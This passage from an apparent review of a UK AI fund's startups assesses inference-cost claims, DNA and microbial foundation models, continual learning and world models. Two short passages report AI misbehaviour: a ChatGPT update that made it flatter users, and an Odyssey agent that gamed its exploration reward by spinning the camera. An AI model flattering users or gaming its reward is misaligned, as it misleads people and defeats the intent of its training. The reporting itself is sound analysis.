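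Some of Doubleword's larger claims combine these savings with those from switching to a different model. Doubleword's *This is what high throughput inference should look like* advertises prices up to 90 per cent below Anthropic's batch service for models in the "same intelligence class", not the same model. On Doubleword's pricing page, a billion input tokens and a billion output tokens cost $5,800 with the open-weight model GLM-5.3 and $24,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores slightly higher on the page's measure of intelligence. Both are real-time prices, so none of that saving comes from waiting longer for results. A customer could get part of the saving by using GLM-5.3 through another supplier.

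#### The tripling on Isambard-AI

The Cabinet Office credits Doubleword with tripling efficiency on Isambard-AI, measured by cost per unit of output. This almost certainly refers to the work in Finn's *Throughputmaxxing*, which describes a threefold increase in the number of tokens per second that part of the machine could generate.

Finn ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, on one node, a group of four connected GPUs. Finn sent the model random prompts of 1,024 tokens and asked for answers of the same length. Because the aim was to maximize total output rather than the speed of individual answers, Finn raised the number of simultaneous requests until the memory for caches was full. Finn started with vLLM, a free and widely used program for running models, and adapted the recommended vLLM settings for a different machine to this one.

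| Set-up | Tokens written per second | Compared with the start | Cost per million at £4.70 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vLLM settings | 5,856 | 1.0 | 89p |
| Separate requests on each GPU | 12,802 | 2.2 | 41p |
| Faster 8-bit arithmetic as well | 17,634 | 3.0 | 30p |

The biggest gain came from changing how the GPUs shared the work. With the first settings, all four worked together on every request. DeepSeek's models compress the cache into a form that is hard to divide, so each GPU had to keep a copy of the cache for every request. Finn instead gave each GPU its own requests, which removed the duplicates and made room for more requests at once.

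The other gain came from faster arithmetic. DeepSeek supplies most of this model's parameters in a 4-bit format, which Isambard-AI's chips cannot use directly. vLLM expands them to 16 bits by default. Finn switched to software from the Chinese company Ant Group that expands them to 8 bits, because the chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second. The software needed some repairs. The switch raised output by almost 40 per cent, because the batches were so large that arithmetic had become the bottleneck even for writing. It should not make the model less accurate, since DeepSeek trained the model using the same 8-bit method.

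The result is real, but narrower than "tripled efficiency" suggests, because it covers only one model on four of Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs. More than half of the improvement came from settings that vLLM already offers, so an experienced engineer starting from a better configuration would have seen a smaller gain. Finn's post quotes a paper that also reports large gains from changing settings. A simple search through possible settings made models run up to 11.5 times as fast as a basic program, compared with about four times for vLLM's default settings.

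The service was also slow for each user. In the middle set-up, the system produced 12,802 tokens a second across 2,752 requests, or fewer than five a second for each request, so an answer took well over three minutes. That speed is fine for work that can wait but too slow for a chatbot.

#### The £2 million government contract

On 2 December 2026 the government gave Doubleword a £2 million contract to provide leading open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months. The company aims to halve the cost of each unit of output.

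How hard the target is to meet depends on the starting point and on whether newer chips count. SemiAnalysis found that, at 40 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's GB300 systems can produce 20 times as many tokens as H100s, which are similar to Isambard-AI's chips. The newer chips cost more, but switching to them could easily meet the target with little help from Doubleword.

Halving the cost again on the same chips would be much harder. Finn measured one step of writing at about 78 milliseconds after the improvements. The three largest items were the main calculations, small supporting operations and communication between the GPUs. If Doubleword removed all the waste that Finn identified in these three, the step would take about 39 milliseconds, almost exactly half, but in practice nobody removes all of it.

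Using many nodes together could bring further savings, because each GPU would hold fewer of the model's parameters and have more room for caches. Isambard-AI's network has been an obstacle because the standard software for this needs GPUs to send instructions directly to their network cards, which Isambard-AI's cards do not allow. *UCCL-EP* describes a way round this that passes the instructions through an ordinary processor, and Finn said that work to adapt it for Isambard-AI was continuing.

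### How the two companies differ

Doubleword would be more useful to a customer running one model on many identical GPUs, and Callosum to one whose agents do varied tasks and who can use several models and types of chip.

The two companies' approaches partly overlap. Doubleword has adapted models to run on AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, and Finn writes that the company wants the cheapest tokens "regardless of what makes them". Doubleword's *Inference Stack* also lists disaggregated inference and choosing the right chip for each workload among its methods. The two companies could end up competing, though Doubleword has shown little sign of breaking tasks into steps for different models, as Callosum does.

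### Could chipmakers and cloud companies do this themselves?

Chip makers and AI companies already do some of this mixing of chips themselves. In April 2026 Intel and the chip start-up SambaNova announced a design that uses GPUs to process prompts and SambaNova's chips to generate answers, according to SemiWiki. AMD (2026) announced a similar system in July, combining its GPUs with Cerebras's giant chips. Cerebras became Callosum's partner a month later, so Callosum's best-known hardware partner also sells its own way of mixing chips. OpenAI (2026) is adding Cerebras machines to its own mix of hardware without Callosum's help. Callosum also has a direct rival in Gimlet Labs, a Stanford spin-out whose cloud service spreads inference across several types of chip, according to Intellyx's *Gimlet Labs*.

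Callosum argues that customers need a neutral supplier. Plural's *Why we invested in Callosum* says that Nvidia, Google and Huawei dominate AI computing with their own complete systems. A chipmaker has little reason to help its customers move work to a competitor. Partnerships between chipmakers usually cover one pair of products, while Callosum's service supported chips from more than half a dozen companies at launch.

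Neutral software can also save a lot of engineering. Connecting five types of GPU to four types of network card takes 20 projects if each pair is connected separately, but only nine with a shared layer in between. Finn uses this argument to explain the value of UCCL, the software behind the Isambard-AI network project. But UCCL's code is public, so companies that need a neutral layer may not pay Callosum for one. Callosum's stronger argument is that it also chooses the models and the workflow, which a chipmaker's software generally leaves to the customer.

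Doubleword faces similar competition. Cerebras has been testing its own batch service, according to its technical documentation, and the large AI developers have had theirs for some time. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* argues that these developers have an advantage in this business. They have more traffic, which makes it easier to fill large batches. Doubleword also builds on free programs that its rivals can use, including vLLM and Nvidia's Dynamo, which handles much of the work of splitting reading from writing.

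Doubleword replies that most competitors have added batch processing to a system built for speed, while it designed its scheduling and pricing for large volumes from the start. A bigger company could copy that, so the advantage may not last. Doubleword has a stronger position with customers such as government departments and banks that need to run open-weight models on computers they control, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's online services can't meet that need at any price.

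AI itself may become a competitor. In the paper Finn quotes, AI agents were still worse at tuning inference than a simple search through the settings, but Finn does not expect that to last.

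## AI models of biology: Prima Mente and Twig Bio

Prima Mente and Twig Bio train foundation models on biological data instead of text. Prima Mente looks for signs of brain disease in DNA fragments from blood. Twig Bio predicts how much of an ingredient a genetically altered microbe will make.

### How a model learns from DNA

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Developers can train a model on DNA much as they would on text, by cutting the sequence into tokens and having the model predict each one from those before it. HyenaDNA treats every letter as a token, while Nucleotide Transformer uses blocks of six, according to *Genome-Factory* (2025). Blocks shorten the sequence, so processing it takes less computation, but changing one letter in a block produces a completely different token.

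A model that guessed letters at random would be right about a quarter of the time. To do better, a model has to learn regularities, such as the patterns that tend to mark the start of a gene. After training, it can turn any stretch of DNA into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures some of those regularities. A developer can then train a much smaller program to answer a particular question from the embedding, such as whether the DNA came from someone with Alzheimer's. The large model needs only raw sequences for training, while the smaller program needs examples with known answers, which are much scarcer.

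The letters alone don't explain how one genome produces hundreds of cell types (Salk Institute, 2026). Cells differ largely in gene expression, meaning which genes they use to make proteins and how heavily they use them. Nearly every cell carries the insulin gene, but only the beta cells of the pancreas express it strongly. Epigenetic regulation is the control of gene expression through chemical changes that don't alter the letters. One such change is methylation, in which a cell attaches a small tag called a methyl group to a C. Most cells have methyl groups around the start of the insulin gene, which help keep it switched off, while beta cells have few. A model given only the letters therefore cannot distinguish beta cells from other cells.

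### Prima Mente: looking for brain disease in blood

Hannah Madan and Ravi Solanki, a physician, founded Prima Mente in 2022. The company has over two dozen staff in London, San Francisco and Dubai, according to GEN, a biotechnology news site.

Prima Mente studies cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. These fragments keep the methylation of the cell they came from, so a blood sample can contain traces of dying neurons. *Native Methylation Sequencing for Detection and Monitoring of Alzheimer's Disease*, by a group that includes the company Resonant, describes a similar approach.

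Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, comes in versions with 90 million, 600 million and 7 billion parameters. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, with and without methyl groups. Each token stands for a letter or a methyl group. GEN reported that Pleiades can reconstruct fragments of cell-free DNA with 83 per cent of the letters right and a 91 per cent match to the original methylation. The accuracy on letters is far above chance, but the methylation match is less striking because roughly three-quarters of the sites where methyl groups usually occur in human DNA are methylated, so a program that always answered "methylated" would also do quite well.

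Niki and colleagues compared Pleiades with two models trained only on DNA letters, Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2, on 18 tasks, including finding the stretches of DNA that switch genes on. After the team corrected a bias it had found in the standard test, the largest Pleiades model came first on 15 of the tasks, according to Decoding Bio's *BioByte 127*. Pleiades also beat Evo 2, another letters-only model, at generating fragments with realistic methylation, but this is weak evidence because Evo 2 wasn't trained on methylation data. A version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, reports that larger Pleiades models did better on every genomic task.

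#### How well it detects Alzheimer's

The evidence on Alzheimer's comes mainly from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Their blood samples contained over 30 billion DNA fragments, or around 370 million per person. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Prima Mente analysed them. The team kept only the fragments from parts of the genome where methylation differs between relevant types of cell. Pleiades turned each one into an embedding. A second model combined the embeddings for each part of the genome, then combined the parts into a single prediction for each person.

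GEN reported a success rate of 89 per cent for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97 per cent when the company added protein markers such as p-tau217. "Success rate" could mean the share of people the model classified correctly, or AUROC, a common measure of medical tests. AUROC is the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1.

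Even an accurate test for Alzheimer's works much better in a memory clinic than for screening the general public. Suppose a test detects 89 per cent of people with the disease and correctly clears 89 per cent of those without it. If half of 1,000 memory clinic patients have Alzheimer's, 89 per cent of the positive results would be right. If only 50 of 1,000 people have it, the test would detect about 45 of them but also give about 105 false positives, so only 30 per cent of the positive results would be right.

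Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models reach their answers, examined what Pleiades was using to detect Alzheimer's. The strongest signal was the length of the DNA fragments. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, and a fragment from one spool is typically 167 letters long, including a short linking piece. Unusually short fragments seemed to be associated with the disease. Goodfire had expected to find methylation, the main thing that sets Pleiades apart from other DNA models.

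Goodfire then built much simpler classifiers from these signals and tested them on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA.

| Signal used | AUROC | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The fragment-length classifier uses just 11 measurements, which Goodfire selected from 2,478 candidates. This is useful to Prima Mente because a regulator would find it easier to assess 11 measurements than 7 billion parameters. It also means a cheap test might be able to do much of what Pleiades does.

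With only 25 people, though, the fragment-length result could be anywhere from slightly better than chance to excellent. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the studies collected their samples instead of the disease. Even the independent test came from the same city, since OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing.

The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, about the same as guessing. Goodfire suggests the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, which would help doctors tell the two diseases apart. But a classifier that failed on unfamiliar data would get the same score.

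Other researchers have tested their models on far more people. *FINGERS-7B* describes a model that uses data on gut bacteria, among other things. It reports an AUROC of 0.92 for Alzheimer's before symptoms appear and checks its results across three trials with 4,950 participants. A large NHS trial, which planned to recruit at 20 centres, is already evaluating a blood test for p-tau217 alone, according to Alzheimer's Society's *UK trial launches to transform Alzheimer's diagnosis with simple blood test*. Pleiades would have to add something to a protein test that doctors may soon have anyway. The rise from 89 to 97 per cent suggests that the two could work well together, but a larger study needs to confirm it.

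#### Oxford, Imperial and Edinburgh

Oxford's main contribution so far appears to be patient data. Imperial College London leads SANDBOX, a Prima Mente-sponsored study that aims to recruit 1,000 patients. It opened in Wales in October 2025, according to MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025), and GEN reported 15 UK sites in February 2026. The chief investigator, Ivan Koychev, works for both Imperial and Prima Mente, which is a reason for an independent team to repeat the study even if the results are good.

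The participants are people aged 50 or over who are waiting for a memory clinic appointment. Surrey and Borders Partnership's *SANDBOX* explains that they give blood, take memory and thinking tests online and do a short speech test. The Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* describes a pilot of a faster way to sort patients that combines p-tau217, epigenetic markers, online tests and an AI risk assessment. The pilot could therefore succeed without showing that Pleiades works, unless the researchers also report how much the epigenetic markers added.

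The government lists the University of Edinburgh as a research partner but does not describe its role. Edinburgh's Western General Hospital is a SANDBOX site with a start date of September 2026, though NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* still lists it as in setup.

#### Diagnosis, understanding and treatment

Prima Mente's strongest results are in diagnosis, where they are promising but come from a small number of people. The company has shown less about what causes the diseases. Fragment length is a clue, but nobody has yet established why it would change in Alzheimer's, and Decoding Bio noted that the biological mechanism behind the model's predictions was unclear.

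The company's main tool for studying causes is PARTHENON, a set of models of individual brain cells. A researcher can change a simulated cell, for example by altering the activity of a gene, and see how the model predicts the cell will respond. An AI assistant called Athena helps plan the experiments. In March 2026 PARTHENON was one of two winners of a $1 million prize, chosen from over 180 entries, and the Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative (2026) plans to offer it free to researchers. The judges praised the platform's design and potential, but this does not show that its predictions hold up in the laboratory. Dementia Researcher's *Agentic AI and the Future of Dementia Research* stresses that such tools still need human review and validation.

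Prima Mente has not shown that it can find a drug. Its closest step so far is a £100,000 award, shared with King's College London, to draw up a shortlist of treatment targets for ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease. *Stage 1 Discovery Award Winners*, published by the Longitude Prize on ALS, lists it as one of 20 teams. GEN wrote in February that designing treatments in-house was on the company's "horizon". Goodfire was probably describing SANDBOX loosely when it wrote in a customer profile that Prima Mente runs "clinical trials for new therapies". SANDBOX tests diagnosis and gives patients no new treatment.

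### Twig Bio: designing microbes that make ingredients

Twig Bio, based in London, engineers microbes to make ingredients by fermentation, much as brewers use yeast to make alcohol. Strain design means choosing genetic changes that make a microbe produce more of the desired ingredient.

For example, yeast doesn't normally make vanillin, the main flavour in vanilla, so an engineer adds genes for the enzymes that convert the yeast's own chemicals into it. Yeast also has enzymes that turn vanillin into something else, so the engineer may delete the genes for those. Other changes can make the yeast turn more of its sugar into vanillin, but too many changes may stop the yeast growing.

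The number of possible designs is enormous. With 20 candidate genes, each of which an engineer can leave alone, delete or make more active, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Companies narrow these down by repeating a cycle:

1. Design: software ranks possible genetic changes.
2. Build: scientists or laboratory robots make the most promising strains.
3. Test: the strains ferment, and instruments measure the titre, or how concentrated the product is in the liquid.
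4. Learn: the team adds the results, including the failures, to its data and retrains the model.

*Canopy*, a workshop paper by Twig Bio staff (Bowden, Legon and Surae, 2026), says that one round can take weeks or months. A better ranking would save time because the company would have to build fewer strains.

The established software for this simulates the chemical reactions in a cell. It is good at ruling out designs the cell cannot support, as Feist Lab's *Predictive Cellular Modeling* explains. But it generally cannot learn from measured titres, and it treats each species separately.

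#### How CANOPY works

Twig Bio's model, CANOPY, learns from a network of biological facts instead of a sequence of letters. The network has 11.2 million links connecting 6.9 million points, each of which represents something like a gene, protein, chemical, strain or experiment. A link might connect a gene to the strain it was deleted from, or a protein to the reaction it speeds up. Models made by other organisations convert protein sequences, chemical structures and text into numbers that CANOPY can use.

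During training, Bowden and colleagues hid 30 per cent of the links between points and had CANOPY predict which pairs they joined. The model also had to fill in missing information about points, estimate how many steps apart two points were, and place related experiments close together. The team then trained a small program to predict titre from CANOPY's embedding of each experiment.

The titre data came from 4,791 fermentation experiments, less than 0.1 per cent of the points in the network. The paper describes the titres in one place as coming from both published studies and Twig Bio's own laboratory, but elsewhere calls all 4,791 records "literature-mined". Russ Tucker, the chief executive, said in April that the company's automated laboratory had built the datasets for training CANOPY. If most of the titres came from other people's papers, the laboratory has contributed less to the published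 result than his statement suggests.

#### What the results show

Bowden and colleagues tested CANOPY on 410 experiments they had kept out of the training targets. They measured its accuracy with R², the share of the variation in titre that a model explains. Always predicting the average would score 0 and perfect predictions would score 1.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Best model using only a table of experimental conditions | 0.24 |
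| Best simpler network model | 0.33 |
| CANOPY, 500 million parameters | 0.38 |
| CANOPY, 3 billion parameters | 0.41 |

An R² of 0.41 means that CANOPY's typical error was about 23 per cent smaller than if it had always predicted the average, compared with 13 per cent for the best table-based model. This is a real improvement, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The abstract on the conference website, also by Bowden and colleagues, gives the best table-based model an R² of 0.13, which would make CANOPY's advantage look larger. The full paper's results support the higher figure used here.

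The test may also have been easier than real use. The team assigned individual experiments to the training and test sets at random, so experiments on closely related strains could appear in both. A company designing a new product would want to know how well the model predicts results for an unfamiliar chemical or species. Bowden and colleagues plan to test this by training on the bacterium *E. coli* and predicting results for yeast. They also acknowledge that they need to try CANOPY on more tasks to justify calling it a foundation model.

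Twig Bio has not published evidence that CANOPY leads to better microbes, and according to the paper, it has not yet measured how many laboratory builds the model saves. The government was therefore generous in April when it described CANOPY as a "validated prototype". The company next plans to have another model propose sets of genetic changes, which CANOPY would score before the laboratory tests the best. In July 2026 CANOPY came second in the genomics category of an award run by Nebius, a cloud computing company, and won $50,000 of computing credits, according to London BioScience Innovation Centre's *twig bio takes 2nd place at the Nebius AI Discovery Awards* (2026).

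### Was the first cohort "pioneering drug discovery"?

The UK government headlined its April press release "AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more", but the rest of it does not mention drugs.

Drug discovery normally starts with a target, usually a protein that affects a disease. Researchers then look for a molecule that acts on the target, and test it in cells and animals before trying it in people. Prima Mente is searching for targets but has not announced a molecule. Nebius' *Scaling Pleiades* gives Prima Mente's goal as making "a drug that saves lives". Twig Bio's methods could help manufacture drugs that others have discovered, since some drugs are already made by fermentation.

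The other five companies make general AI software, so the headline's reference to "drug discovery" is based on Prima Mente's ambitions. The trade publication pharmaphorum used a more accurate headline, *Neurology, biomanufacturing startups bag UK AI funding*. "Drug discovery" is a much better description of Isomorphic Labs and Potential Sciences, which the fund backed later.

### Where supercomputers help and where laboratory data runs out

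The government said it gave computing time to companies whose progress depended on it, but in Twig Bio's own paper, Bowden and colleagues concluded that the company's CANOPY model was "likely data-bound", meaning that it needed more experiments rather than more parameters. Training the 3-billion-parameter version took 160 chip-hours on Dawn, the Cambridge supercomputer, compared with seven for the 500-million-parameter version, and increased R² from 0.38 to 0.41.

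The work took about 1,500 chip-hours, including the searches for good settings, or 0.3 per cent of the average award to the six companies. The paper's acknowledgements mention Dawn but not Sovereign AI, so it is unclear whether even those hours were part of the April award. Twig Bio's plans would use more computing time, and include adding far more protein sequences and predicted structures to the network. These could improve how CANOPY represents biology in general, but they would not add any measured titres.

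In the United States, the national laboratory Berkeley Lab (2026) and its partners plan to first produce very large biological datasets through automated experiments, then use them and decades of existing results to build models for microbial engineering.

Prima Mente has a stronger case for supercomputer time. Nebius, which supplies the company with commercial computing, says that Prima Mente is now working through a pool of 60 trillion tokens, over 30 times what it used for Pleiades, and has scaled up a test model to 10 billion parameters. It plans to go beyond 100 billion. The test model processes about 9,000 tokens a second on each chip, which gives a rough idea of the computing involved:

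| Training run | GPU-hours | Compared with an average award of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1.9 trillion tokens (the largest current Pleiades) | 41,000 | A twelfth |
| 10 billion parameters, 60 trillion tokens | 1.9 million | Nearly 4 times |
| 100 billion parameters, 60 trillion tokens | 19 million | 37 times |

The last of these would occupy all of Isambard-AI for nearly five months. An average award is enough for useful experiments at the current size but far too little for the model the company wants to build.

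It is harder to say how much a larger model would improve diagnosis. Any two people's DNA is about 99.9 per cent identical, so many of the extra letters will be repeats. The new information will come mostly from methylation and other measurements, which are expensive to collect. Common datasets cover only 1 to 3 per cent of the roughly 28 million sites in the genome where methylation usually occurs, according to *A New Paradigm for Genome-wide DNA Methylation Prediction Without Methylation Input*.

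Patients with a reliable diagnosis are scarcer still. Pleiades was trained on trillions of tokens, but the Alzheimer's classifier was trained on only 81 people. SANDBOX could help more with this shortage than supercomputer time could. Goodfire's fragment-length test on 25 people gave an AUROC with an uncertainty range 0.39 wide. A similar test on 1,000 people would narrow that range to about 0.06.

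## AI that learns by acting: Cursive, Odyssey and Ineffable Intelligence

Cursive, Odyssey and Ineffable Intelligence all work on AI that learns from actions and their results, but they mean different things by it. Cursive wants its agents to keep improving while customers use them. Odyssey builds models that predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action. Ineffable wants to build a system that learns mainly from its own trial and error instead of from human text.

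### One robot, three kinds of learning

Suppose a warehouse buys a robot arm that stacks boxes. Each company's approach would teach it something different.

| Approach | What the system would learn | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Cursive | How to do the job better in this particular warehouse | Records of the robot's work after installation, including corrections by staff |
| Odyssey | How the boxes will move if the arm pushes, lifts or drops them | Video of many kinds of scene, some of it with a record of the actions |
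| Ineffable | Which movements produce a stable stack | The robot's own attempts, each with a score |

If the warehouse started using boxes with a slippery coating, a robot built on Cursive's idea would drop a few, and corrections from staff would gradually change its grip. Odyssey's model might predict the slip before the arm moved, if its training videos included enough slippery objects. But the model wouldn't choose the robot's actions, so the robot would also need a program that does, called a policy. Ineffable's system would try different grips and keep the ones that scored well, without anyone demonstrating them.

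The example doesn't fit Cursive well, because the company makes software agents, not robots. One machine could also combine these approaches. DeepMind's MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, learned by trial and error to predict the results of its moves, then used those predictions to decide what to play.

### Cursive: agents that keep learning after release

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters once they release it. An agent can still keep notes on a customer's preferences and read them at the start of each job, but the notes take up space in every request and don't change the model. Continual learning means updating the parameters as the model gains new experience.

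#### Why continual learning is hard

The best-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Suppose two numbers in the robot's model control its grip, and both start at 5. Light boxes need the numbers to add up to 10, and heavy boxes need the first number to be 8. If the robot trains only on heavy boxes, the first number rises to 8 and the second stays at 5. The total is then 13, so the robot can no longer handle light boxes. Changing the second number to 2 would have suited both kinds of box, but the robot can't learn that from heavy boxes alone. A real model has billions of these numbers, called parameters, and many skills share them.

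The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which in this case would bring the second number down to 2. That takes extra computing, and the developer has to keep the old data, which may belong to a former customer. Another method makes it harder to change the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, which protects old skills but leaves less capacity to learn new ones.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has a stake in the claim, having co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. The main published evidence for the algorithm concerns a different problem, which is that networks can lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 *Nature* paper,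 Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of small image tasks in a row, and the networks gradually became worse at learning new ones. In one test, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Continual backprop prevented this by regularly resetting a few little-used parts of the network, but a network that remains able to learn may still forget what it learned before.

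Feedback from real use is also noisy. A customer who accepts an agent's work may be satisfied, in a hurry or unaware of a mistake. Small improvements are hard to detect even when the feedback is accurate. If an update raises an agent's success rate from 80 to 82 per cent, the developer needs results from about 6,000 tasks with each version to be reasonably sure that the difference is not due to luck. One customer may take months to produce that many.

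An agent's behaviour can also drift in ways nobody intended. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI had released that update on purpose and could reverse it within days. If an agent updates itself all the time, a bank that approved it in January could be using a different, untested version by June. To prevent this, every version would need safeguards, such as a fixed set of tests to pass before each change and an older copy to fall back on.

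#### What Cursive has published

Cursive does not appear to have published any research or test results by December 2026, so outsiders cannot judge how far it has solved these problems. Its chief executive, Talfan Evans, was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and the company has about 15 staff, according to the newsletter Stealth Startup Spy. The government says other senior people from DeepMind helped found it but does not name them.

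*Data Curation via Joint Example Selection Further Accelerates Multimodal Learning*, a 2024 paper that Evans wrote at DeepMind with three colleagues, describes a way to choose training data by scoring batches of possible examples. A batch's score is the error of the model in training minus the error of a second model that has already learned from carefully chosen data. A high score means the batch is still difficult for the first model but learnable. Models trained on the highest-scoring batches beat the best earlier models with up to 13 times fewer training steps and a tenth of the computing. A similar method could help an agent pick out useful lessons from messy records of its own work. But the team tested the method on existing collections of images and captions, which is much easier than learning from live customers.

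It is also unclear how central continual learning is to Cursive's business. The UK government wrote in April that the company was building agents that improve with use, based on models for "behavioural prediction and long-horizon reasoning". The University of Bristol describes the company's work as AI for real-time content on the internet, and Stealth Startup Spy describes it as software that generates what each user sees. Evans's statement for the launch was about building generative AI into ordinary software and did not mention learning from use.

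These descriptions could be consistent. An app that composes a different screen for each user constantly produces evidence about what people do next, which a model of behaviour could learn from. If so, Cursive's first product may be closer to an adaptive website than to the general-purpose learning agent that the government described. The only later news is from June, when Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, listed Cursive among the companies building on British infrastructure. Hazell works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI.

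### Odyssey: predicting what happens next

Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke founded Odyssey after working on self-driving cars. Cameron was a vice-president at the American company Cruise, and Hawke was a founding engineer at Wayve, which hosted the fund's launch. Odyssey has a research team in the UK and operations in California.

People use the term "world model" loosely, so Hawke defined it in a talk reported in Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it*. In Hawke's sense, a world model learns how the world changes and generates possible futures one step at a time, depending on the actions it is given. Air Street's investment arm is an early backer of Odyssey.

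#### How the model generates a moment

An ordinary video generator produces a whole clip at once, so the viewer cannot change the ending halfway through. A world model produces one frame, waits for any new action, then produces the next. If *x* stands for frames and *a* for actions, it learns the probability

P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

which means the chance of each possible next frame, given every frame and action so far. In practice the model can only take in a limited stretch of the past.

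Cameron (2026), in *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max*, describes the design of one of the company's larger models. It works roughly like this:

1. The user presses a key or types an instruction, and the software converts it into numbers.
2. The model combines these with compressed versions of earlier frames, which it keeps in a KV cache like the one in a language model.
3. It starts the new frame as random noise and removes the noise in a few steps, guided by the past and the action.
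4. The software expands the result into a picture, shows it to the user and adds it to the history.

The process has to be fast. *Introducing Odyssey-1* (Cameron, 2025) reports that Odyssey's first public model could respond to an action in as little as 40 milliseconds.

A good prediction also depends on things out of sight. Cameron (2025), in *The Dawn of a World Simulator*, gives the example of someone who starts running a bath and leaves the room for several minutes. The water keeps rising, so a model that only remembered the last view of the bath would be wrong when the person came back. Cameron argues that a model will learn to track such changes if its training videos are long enough to include both the start and the result.

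Video shows what happened but usually not the action that caused it. A clip of a falling box may not show whether an arm pushed it or let go. Developers therefore add recordings in which the actions are known. Nvidia trained its rival model, Cosmos 3, on 400 million videos along with action data from people and robots, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). Odyssey combines internet video, physics simulations and footage licensed from companies that fit cameras to workers.

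#### Why errors build up

The model uses each frame it generates as part of the input for the next one. If a box is slightly the wrong shape in one frame, the model bases the next frame on that shape and may distort it further. The model is trained mostly on real video, so after enough mistakes its input is unlike anything it has learned from, and its predictions get even worse.

Small errors matter because there are so many frames. At 30 frames a second, a minute of video has 1,800 frames and five minutes have 9,000. If the total error grew by 0.1 per cent with each frame, it would be about 1.35 times its starting size after ten seconds, six times after a minute and 8,000 times after five minutes. The rate is invented, and real errors grow less regularly, but the example shows why a model can look excellent in a short clip and fail in a long one.

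Language models also build on their own output, but Cameron argues that the problem is smaller for them because text has far fewer possibilities than video. The company reduced the problem in Odyssey-1 by training the model further on a small set of places, which kept the video stable for longer but made the model less general. For Odyssey-2 Max, it instead used a final stage of training on long sequences to make the model more stable over time.

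The company has also trained an AI agent to look for mistakes in its world model. In a project called PROWL, the agent explored a generated version of the game Minecraft and earned a reward whenever it found a situation that the model predicted badly. Odyssey then trained the model on those situations. At first the agent stood still and spun the camera very fast, which produced many bad predictions but nothing worth learning, so the team added a penalty for behaving too differently from an agent that was playing the game. Hawke reported a clear improvement in the world model.

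#### What Odyssey has released

*The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here* (Cameron, 2026) compares Odyssey's progress to GPT-2, the 2019 language model that was impressive but not yet very useful. Odyssey has since released several more systems.

| System | Date | What it does | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey-1 | May 2025 | Generates a place that the user can explore | 5 minutes or more of video, at $1 to $2 per user per hour |
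| Odyssey-2 Pro | January 2026 | Lets developers add generated scenes to their own apps | About a third of the size of Odyssey-2 Max |
| Odyssey-2 Max | April 2026 | Simulates physical events more accurately | Over 2 minutes of video in tests |
| Starchild-1 | May 2026 | Generates pictures and sound together | Each frame lasts about half as long as a single speech sound |
| Agora-1 | By June 2026 | Lets several people share one generated world | One H100 chip, at about $1.50 an hour |
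| Odyssey-3 | October 2026 | Controls robots, cars and drones | 14 billion parameters |

The evidence that larger models understand physics better is mixed. Odyssey-2 Max scored 58.52 on the physics part of VBench 2, which tests realism in generated video. Odyssey-2 Pro scored 49.67, and the best Nvidia model in the comparison scored 44.92. On another physics test, PAI-Bench, the same Nvidia model came slightly ahead, by 93.50 to 93.02. Cameron writes that the larger model also improved the consistency of objects and backgrounds and the smoothness of motion, but the figures in the same post show small falls in all three.

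*Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base* (Popa, 2026) reports that Odyssey-3 Pro, the more accurate version of the latest model, scored 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, the highest result on that leaderboard. The test gives a model the start of a video of a real physics experiment and compares the model's continuation with what happened. Odyssey took the best of eight attempts at each task, which can raise a score considerably. If attempts varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of eight would typically be about 7 points above the average. A robot would not get the same benefit, because it would have to act before any of its eight predictions could be checked.

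#### From generated video to working robots

Odyssey's results with real machines are more useful evidence than these scores. After training on tens of hours of robot demonstrations, Odyssey-3 controlled robot arms and recovered from mistakes that the demonstrations did not include, such as a missed grasp. It also drove a car on public roads in India with a policy trained on about 20 hours of driving. Flexion, a robotics company, used the model for humanoid robots, and Odyssey says the robots kept working through changes in lighting that made the other systems in the test fail.

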